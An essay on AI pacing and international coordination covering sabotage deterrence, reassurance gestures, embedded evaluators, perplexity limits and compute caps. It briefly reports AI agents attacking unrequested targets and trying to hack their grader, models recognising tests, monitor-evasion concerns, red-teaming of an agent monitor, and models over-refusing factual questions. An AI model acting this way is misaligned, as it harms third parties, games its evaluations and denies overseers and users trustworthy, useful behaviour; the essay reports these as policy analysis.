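Critics doubt that a state would dare carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling a project rather than punishing its owner, so it doesn't need the guaranteed retaliation that nuclear deterrence does. That is true, but the victim could still retaliate.

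The RAND researchers also argue that the threat gives a determined state little reason to stop, because stopping means losing the project anyway. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state building it, and sabotage has a 50% chance of ending the project. Carrying on is then worth 50 before losses, and stopping is worth nothing. The threat works only if the wasted investment and the damage from the attack total more than 50. Hendrycks and Khoja reply with a more modest claim than that sabotage would deter the project. They say MAIM would still be useful if the state carried on, because the state would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less alarming methods.

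A second dispute is about red lines, the points at which a state would respond with sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at *intelligence recursion*, by which they mean AI systems doing AI research fully autonomously. They add that vague lines can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

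That comparison is flawed because everyone can see a blackout, but few people can see how much of a company's research is done by AI. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, and it might also have little time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years.

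AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes the mistakes that poor visibility could cause. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less infrastructure than American models. Arnold adds that states would have reason to spread false information understating their progress, and that spies sent to monitor a project could also steal from it.

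Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM didn't create the uncertainty, but an analyst's mistake is more likely to end in an attack if states have prepared to sabotage one another.

### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would be slow and expensive enough to hold the project back. Their answer is stronger while frontier training needs huge sites, and will weaken as developers get better at spreading a training run across many smaller ones.

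Sabotage can also make its target more determined to continue. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme, although it forced the Iraqis onto a slower technical route. An AI project that survived an attack might likewise continue with more government support and less openness.

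### When good security looks like a threat

Under MAIM, rival governments worry even about stronger security for model weights, because it makes a project harder to watch and disable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff largely requires security strong enough to keep advanced models away from non-state groups, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Developers would find that balance hard to strike, since a criminal group might exploit the same weakness as a foreign intelligence service. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM.

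*Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to racing but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left as a deterrent. The attacks in the first two rows of the table above would no longer work, and a frightened state would have to choose between a military strike and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival ignores milder interference, refuses to negotiate and protects its project more heavily, other states will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. Kydd's reasoning about arms races suggests that the extra protection is weak evidence, because almost any peaceful state would also protect its data centres after an attack. Refusing to negotiate is better evidence, though a government may also refuse because it doesn't want to be seen giving in to threats.

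### Making sabotage pointless

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to make one. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that those projects and the wider society be made better able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, and defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

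Resilience lowers s, so an attack needs a higher p to be worthwhile. But Mazarr's list of measures includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which could also raise p. Suppose a state's suspicion of its rival, p, is 15% and an attack's chance of success, s, is 50%. With L at 100 and C at 10, an attack would save an expected 7.5, less than C, so the state holds back. If the rival hides its facilities, s might fall to 30% while p rises to 40%. An attack would then save an expected 12, giving the state reason to go ahead. Visible spare capacity could lower s without raising p.

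Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment will make an attack tempting. Mazarr concedes that one clear threshold could create such a moment. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes the assumption of gradual progress less secure, although a company can double its pace without making a sudden leap.

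### Whether deterrence can replace verification

The threat of sabotage could replace trust, but states would still need to know what their rivals were doing, because the threat deters a rival from racing only if racing makes an attack much more likely than holding back does.

Suppose a state would gain 30 from racing and lose 60 if sabotaged. If its rivals attack 80% of racing projects and 10% of restrained ones, racing raises its expected loss from sabotage by 42, so it does better to restrain itself. If its rivals are worse at telling the two apart, and still attack 80% of racing projects but also 40% of restrained ones, racing raises that loss by only 24, so the state does better to race.

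Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They call transparency and verification "prerequisites for enforcing finer-grained restrictions", and Delaney writes that lasting stability "depends crucially on verification". Hendrycks and Khoja differ from many critics mainly in expecting the threat of sabotage to come before verification. They doubt that states will rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and they think the threat could give them one.

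The threat of sabotage could make inspections harder to arrange. A state that expects sabotage has more reason than others to fear what inspectors would learn about its sites, but if it refuses to admit them, its rivals may think their suspicions are confirmed.

Deterrence requires more verification for some limits than for others. Satellites and spies might be enough to enforce a ban on very large data centres. To enforce a ban on fully autonomous AI research, a state would need reliable information from inside its rivals' companies. Without it, the state could sabotage a company that was complying with the ban.

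## One-sided steps to reassure rivals

A developer that wants its rivals to believe in its restraint can act alone, without waiting for inspectors or a treaty. *Reassurance* means doing something the developer would be unlikely to do if it planned to exploit its rivals' restraint, in order to convince them that it has no such plan.

### What makes a gesture convincing

Kydd had shown that arming can be reasonable grounds for suspicion. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he considered how to remove that suspicion. He argued that a gesture is informative only if a player that meant to exploit others would lose too much by making it.

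Suppose being trusted is worth 6 to a developer that would keep its side of a bargain (a cooperator) and 4 to one that would race as soon as its rival slowed down (an exploiter). The exploiter values trust less because its advantage lasts only until the rival notices. Both would sacrifice 1 to be trusted, so the rival would learn nothing from a sacrifice that small. Only the cooperator would sacrifice 5, since the exploiter would end up 1 worse off. Neither would sacrifice more than 6.

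A real rival can only guess at these values. If trust were equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 to an exploiter, half of exploiters would give up 5 to gain it. Seeing a developer make that sacrifice would raise a rival's confidence that the developer is not an exploiter from 50% to 67%. A sacrifice of 1 would raise it only to 53%.

What matters is a gesture's net loss to the developer making it. A gesture that loses the developer 5 but brings in publicity worth 4 has a net loss of 1. The best gestures impose a larger loss on an exploiter than on a cooperator. By admitting an inspector, a cooperator might lose 1 in time and leaked secrets, while an exploiter might lose 5 because the inspector would probably expose it. This separates the two as well as a flat loss of 5 does, and the cooperator keeps most of the benefit.

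Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions far more than one that only wanted to defend itself, and Western governments could watch the divisions leave. AI developers have also made several one-sided gestures, but in most of them the developer gave up less than Gorbachev did, and rivals have a much harder time seeing whether it followed through.

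### The slowdowns of 2026

In August 2026 METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI reportedly paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of such incidents.

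These slowdowns are weak evidence of how either company would treat a rival that held back. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers needs to fix the problem before it can sell the agents with confidence, so even a company determined to win the race might have paused. It would be better evidence if a company paused in response to a rival's pause, with no accident to explain its decision.

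Outsiders also had trouble checking, because satellite images cannot show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. METR had staff inside Anthropic that September who could have compared the company's account with internal records, but OpenAI's rivals had to rely on what OpenAI told them.

A developer's own report that it has paused training is some evidence that it has, because a company that invents a pause has to keep everyone who works on training quiet about it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. An incomplete report is more likely than a false one. A developer could announce that it had stopped training its largest model without mentioning that it had moved the researchers to a slightly smaller one.

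Anthropic's slowdown in 2026 also included a delay of at least six weeks, and a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when OpenAI is only a few points behind on Epoch AI's combined score. The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, they lose about 2.8 days of progress. For a company that introduces a model every three months, that is about 3% of its progress, a loss that an exploiter might readily accept.

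The wait will set a developer's research back further as AI does more of the work. If a new model doubled the pace of research, the same wait would set it back 14 days. A developer that still followed the rule then would give its rivals much better evidence than it does today. Rivals would need someone inside the company to confirm this, though, because the rule covers internal use, which customers don't see.

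### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, refusing up to 70% in some tests, and that they resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3.

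This is the only one of these gestures a rival could check for itself. It also continued despite a commercial dispute. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

The companies gave up little in the exercise, however, because customers could already use all the models. It also revealed nothing about the scale of either company's training or what it was building next. Even a specialist has trouble establishing a model's limits from outside. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the results to show the limits of its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more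 tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators' job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, to report incidents, and to help assess both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development.

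On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access, and that it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had already had people on site since 12 August. They stayed until 29 October, and their combined hours came to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

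EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic's terms give METR roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

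Those terms restrict Anthropic more than the ones for METR's heavily redacted November assessment, when METR agreed to let the company remove any non-public information. Once the first report under the stricter terms is published, rivals will know more about how much embedded evaluators can disclose.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR's *Updates* list an earlier, smaller project inside OpenAI, a three-week exercise published in October. In it, one METR employee and one from Redwood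 Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

An evaluator can often answer a rival's question without giving away what the developer wants to protect. The questions below are examples.

| What a rival wants to know | What the evaluator could publish | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
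| Did the company stop training when it said it did? | The dates, and whether other training continued | What the runs were for |
| Does it wait 14 days before using a new model in research? | The number of times it broke the rule | What the model can do |
| Does it run the safety tests it describes? | Which tests it ran and how long it spent | Techniques that would also improve a model |
| Is a training run within an announced limit? | Yes or no | The compute used and the training method |

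Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Outside scientists could then judge both the company and the evaluator. Publishing the evidence would also help rivals, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. They learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for a competitor to copy what they describe.

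Sharing detailed evidence about precautions seems reasonable, because an account of how a company monitors its agents can help a competitor become safer without helping it train a stronger model. Evidence about pace is riskier, because a rival that learns it is only slightly behind may speed up. An evaluator could therefore describe a company's precautions in detail but report only whether the company stayed within its limits.

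The developer also has to trust the evaluator with its secrets. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the people working on an evaluation see what the model writes. Such care is necessary. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

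An evaluator's good relations with companies can make its reports less useful to their rivals. In its risk report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that it had offered companies a way to leave the exercise silently, objected to relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. If a company can leave without anyone knowing, its rivals can't be reassured by a lack of bad news about it.

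### Gestures from companies with something to sell

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. Karpf argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

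By Kydd's reasoning, a gesture that helps to sell shares is weak evidence of good intentions. But rivals are more likely to copy a practice that benefits the company adopting it, an advantage that Kydd's theory leaves out, and copying it may make them safer whatever anyone intended. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators fits that account.

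Karpf also doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's backers pay them the same as its staff, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

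Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Similar ties to a client's employees might require an accountant to decline an audit.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. METR has some financial independence, since it took no money from Anthropic for its work there and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The Accenture arrangement is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges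 in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

The evaluators' lack of authority matters less for reassurance than for regulation, because a rival mainly needs to find out that something is wrong, while a regulator needs the power to stop the company. Anthropic can expel METR, but its competitors would take that as a warning. Revocable access is therefore still useful, provided the company can't revoke it secretly. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would partly address Karpf's point about banks.

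An evaluator's social ties to the developer it inspects are a bigger problem with some rivals than with others. OpenAI also uses METR and knows how it works. A Chinese developer would see METR as an American nonprofit whose staff have friends at the company they are inspecting, and would probably want an evaluator it had helped to choose.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The Center counted more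 than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawal in February of its promise to pause alone. Anthropic can reply that admitting evaluators is different, because outsiders can see whether it is keeping that commitment, and keeping it doesn't require the company to fall behind. But a developer that abandoned one promise when it became burdensome has given rivals reason to question whether it will keep the next one if that becomes burdensome too.

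### What the United States could do alone

Even a company that convinced everyone of its good intentions might not reassure a foreign government, which also has to worry about what Washington would do with the company's models. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" another country, meaning use powerful AI to threaten that country's survival. By restraint they mean a limit on how a government uses AI, not on how developers build it. They aim to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely.

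Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may have different goals, or the current one may want more once domination becomes possible.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

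| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
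| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping its word | Assets placed in escrow | The sum may be too small, and there is little precedent |

Sunk costs fail here because the aggressor values trust more than the peaceful state does, the reverse of Kydd's example, in which an exploiter valued trust at 4 and a cooperator at 6. If winning trust gives an aggressive state time to gain absolute power, it might value trust at 100 and accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would. A cost that falls only on the aggressor could still work. If the United States handed over assets that it would forfeit by violating anyone's rights, a peaceful government would expect to get them all back. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and someone would have to hold them where a dominant United States could not take them.

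A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible. The United States could try to build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that refuse to use them even on a government's orders. Patell and Guest call these *foreclosure guarantees* and list serious difficulties. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo refusal training. A rival would have to confirm that the known systems are harmless and that no secret ones exist. A harmless system might still invent something that people could use as a weapon, or help build a successor without the guarantee.

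For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy consists mostly of assurances that a government could give whether or not it meant them, but it can provide fresh evidence as governments change and show whether anyone believes the reassurance. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that define how a model should behave. Such a passage would be a signal even if officials could get around it, and a stronger one if the law made it hard to remove. Tamper-proof hardware such as flexHEGs might eventually keep certain abilities out of AI systems, but could take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also consider changes to institutions, including rules for how the government uses AI internally and who can start a war.

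None of this would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States was about to gain decisive power and wanted to use it. Most governments would be less certain, so a modest change in their view of American intentions could be enough. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that AI can confer decisive power, a 60% chance that the United States is on course to get it, and a 60% chance that it would use that power to trample China. The chance of all three is 29%. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 35%, the combined chance falls to 17%. In the earlier example of sabotage, an open cyberattack was worthwhile when this chance was above 20%, so China would no longer have that reason to attack. If the officials were sure of the first two points, the same reassurance would lower the combined chance only from 60% to 35%, and the attack would still look worthwhile.

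### Whether restraint invites exploitation

A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to one that doesn't, especially if it pauses. Under Kydd's theory, it can limit this risk by starting with a small step and going further only if the rival responds.

With the earlier assurance payoffs, moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint raises each developer's payoff by 7. If a short pause lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and might persuade the rival, it is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above about 14%. Holding back for the whole race without any sign from the rival required 50% confidence. However, a pause short enough to be safe may also be short enough for an exploiter to fake, and a developer that keeps pausing without a response from the rival will lose a little more each time.

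Embedded evaluators avoid much of this problem because a developer can admit them without slowing its work. A rival has little to exploit unless secrets leak.

Amodei's plan limits the risk in another way, by keeping export controls in place during a slowdown and talks with China. In his November essay, he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The controls would make it harder for China to take advantage of an American slowdown, but they also make the slowdown less reassuring to officials in Beijing, who could read it as an offer to go slowly while staying ahead.

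Patell and Guest face the same objection about concessions to adversaries. They answer that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since even a war it won would do it severe harm, and that it would give up only the ability to destroy other countries. During the Cold War, American governments at times designed their nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a war. A promise to give up the ability to destroy other countries leaves a country's own defences intact, so it is much less risky than a company stopping training in the hope that its competitors will follow.

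## Agreements among companies

Companies that agree to slow down together risk less than a company that slows down alone, provided each can tell whether the others are complying. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs asked for tools to pace AI development, and several proposals followed that autumn. Some would limit how capable models become, while others would limit the compute companies spend on improving them or restrict what companies do after a model fails a safety test.

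### Limits on capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that frontier developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until researchers had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token, or fragment of text. The tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens, the *loss*, or log-perplexity, is

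loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has done so using internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are derived from them.

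| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

A perplexity score would give rivals evidence of better training methods, which satellite images and chip counts can't, because a company's loss usually falls when it finds one. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

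OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to have safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But neither OpenAI essay names anyone outside the companies who would check the scores.

The scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 400-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second's splits it into 150, the first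 reports a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.60. A common limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but let the first continue training.

Defenders of the proposal replied that it was not yet specific and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right about the tokens, since both losses come to 0.225 when divided by characters. The choice of text is a bigger problem. Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But each company measures its loss on its own code, so a company with repetitive code would score better with an identical model. To compare scores fairly, the companies would need a test passage that none of them had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret.

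Kaplan's main objection is that the loss does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz also finds that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the company's progress in that time.

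Such a limit would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan adds that a company could, at almost no cost, make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Davidmanheim accepts this but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

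Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan suggests three: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover far more of what worries a rival but are harder to measure. Models can recognise when they are being tested, and even METR could estimate only roughly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

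The companies would also have to agree on when to move past a limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone for doing so is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. In that case, the first limit could last for years, and the company held back longest would have the strongest incentive to declare the milestone reached.

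### Limits on research compute

Stein-Perlman also objects that companies stopped by a capability limit would keep finding better ways to train. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the same concern to Anthropic. The improvements would accumulate, and models could advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone stole the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies use for research.

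*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check such a cap. First, a company logs all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on which chips, plus details such as the model and data involved.

The company then converts the different chips to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. In the example of a company that isn't pacing itself, the shares are as follows.

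| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows add up to 66% for capabilities. In a second example, a company that is pacing itself uses 20% of its compute for capabilities and 51% to serve customers. Much of the compute taken away from research is therefore used to earn money, which makes this kind of slowdown easier to accept than one that leaves chips idle.

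Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It also describes around 30 of the projects it classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute went to wrongly classed projects, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%, though the cumulative chance would grow with each new report. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

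Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and later in financial filings. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could misreport its compute or reclassify its research. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means six points of total compute, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%. The difference would matter in a close race, but a rival could still be sure that the company had cut its research well below 66%. The 6% estimate rests on their analysis of possible loopholes,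 so a trial at a real company could change it.

Deciding which activities an agreement should restrict is also difficult. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a narrower definition than the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does. A narrower definition would let companies put their remaining compute into safety and let outsiders keep their access to models. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, because restricting some harmless research does less damage than exempting research that speeds up progress.

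The companies would also have to choose between capping the share of compute used for capabilities research and capping the amount. A company that cut its share from 66% to 20% but bought 3.3 times as many chips would do as much capabilities research as before. A cap on chip-hours would prevent that, but rivals could check it only if the company also disclosed its total compute, which would reveal more about its plans.

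### Pausing when a model fails a test

The idea of tying a shared pause to test results dates from before any of these proposals. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set it out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
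4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step turns a one-sided pause into an agreement. Without it, a company that found something alarming would have to carry on or let its rivals get ahead. A company might still avoid tests it expected to fail. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, in which developers pause because of public pressure, an agreement, the findings of a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. A shared auditor would reassure rivals most, because it could apply the same tests to everyone.

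Needless pauses would be common if every failed test stopped the whole industry. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and a safe model has a 5% chance of failing. The industry would then have one needless pause a year on average. If a model had to fail a second, independent test before a pause, needless pauses would happen about once every 20 years, but some dangerous models would pass the second test.

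When a developer reports that a model failed a test, rivals also learn that a model can do whatever the test looked for. Developers could limit what rivals learn by announcing only the general type of danger and leaving the details to the auditor.

### The White House Accord

Rival American companies have already signed an agreement that commits them to much less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by their boards.

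The accord is not legally binding, although the White House was considering making it so. Its terms do not include slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could satisfy its auditors while training as fast as it liked, so a rival worried about pace would learn very little.

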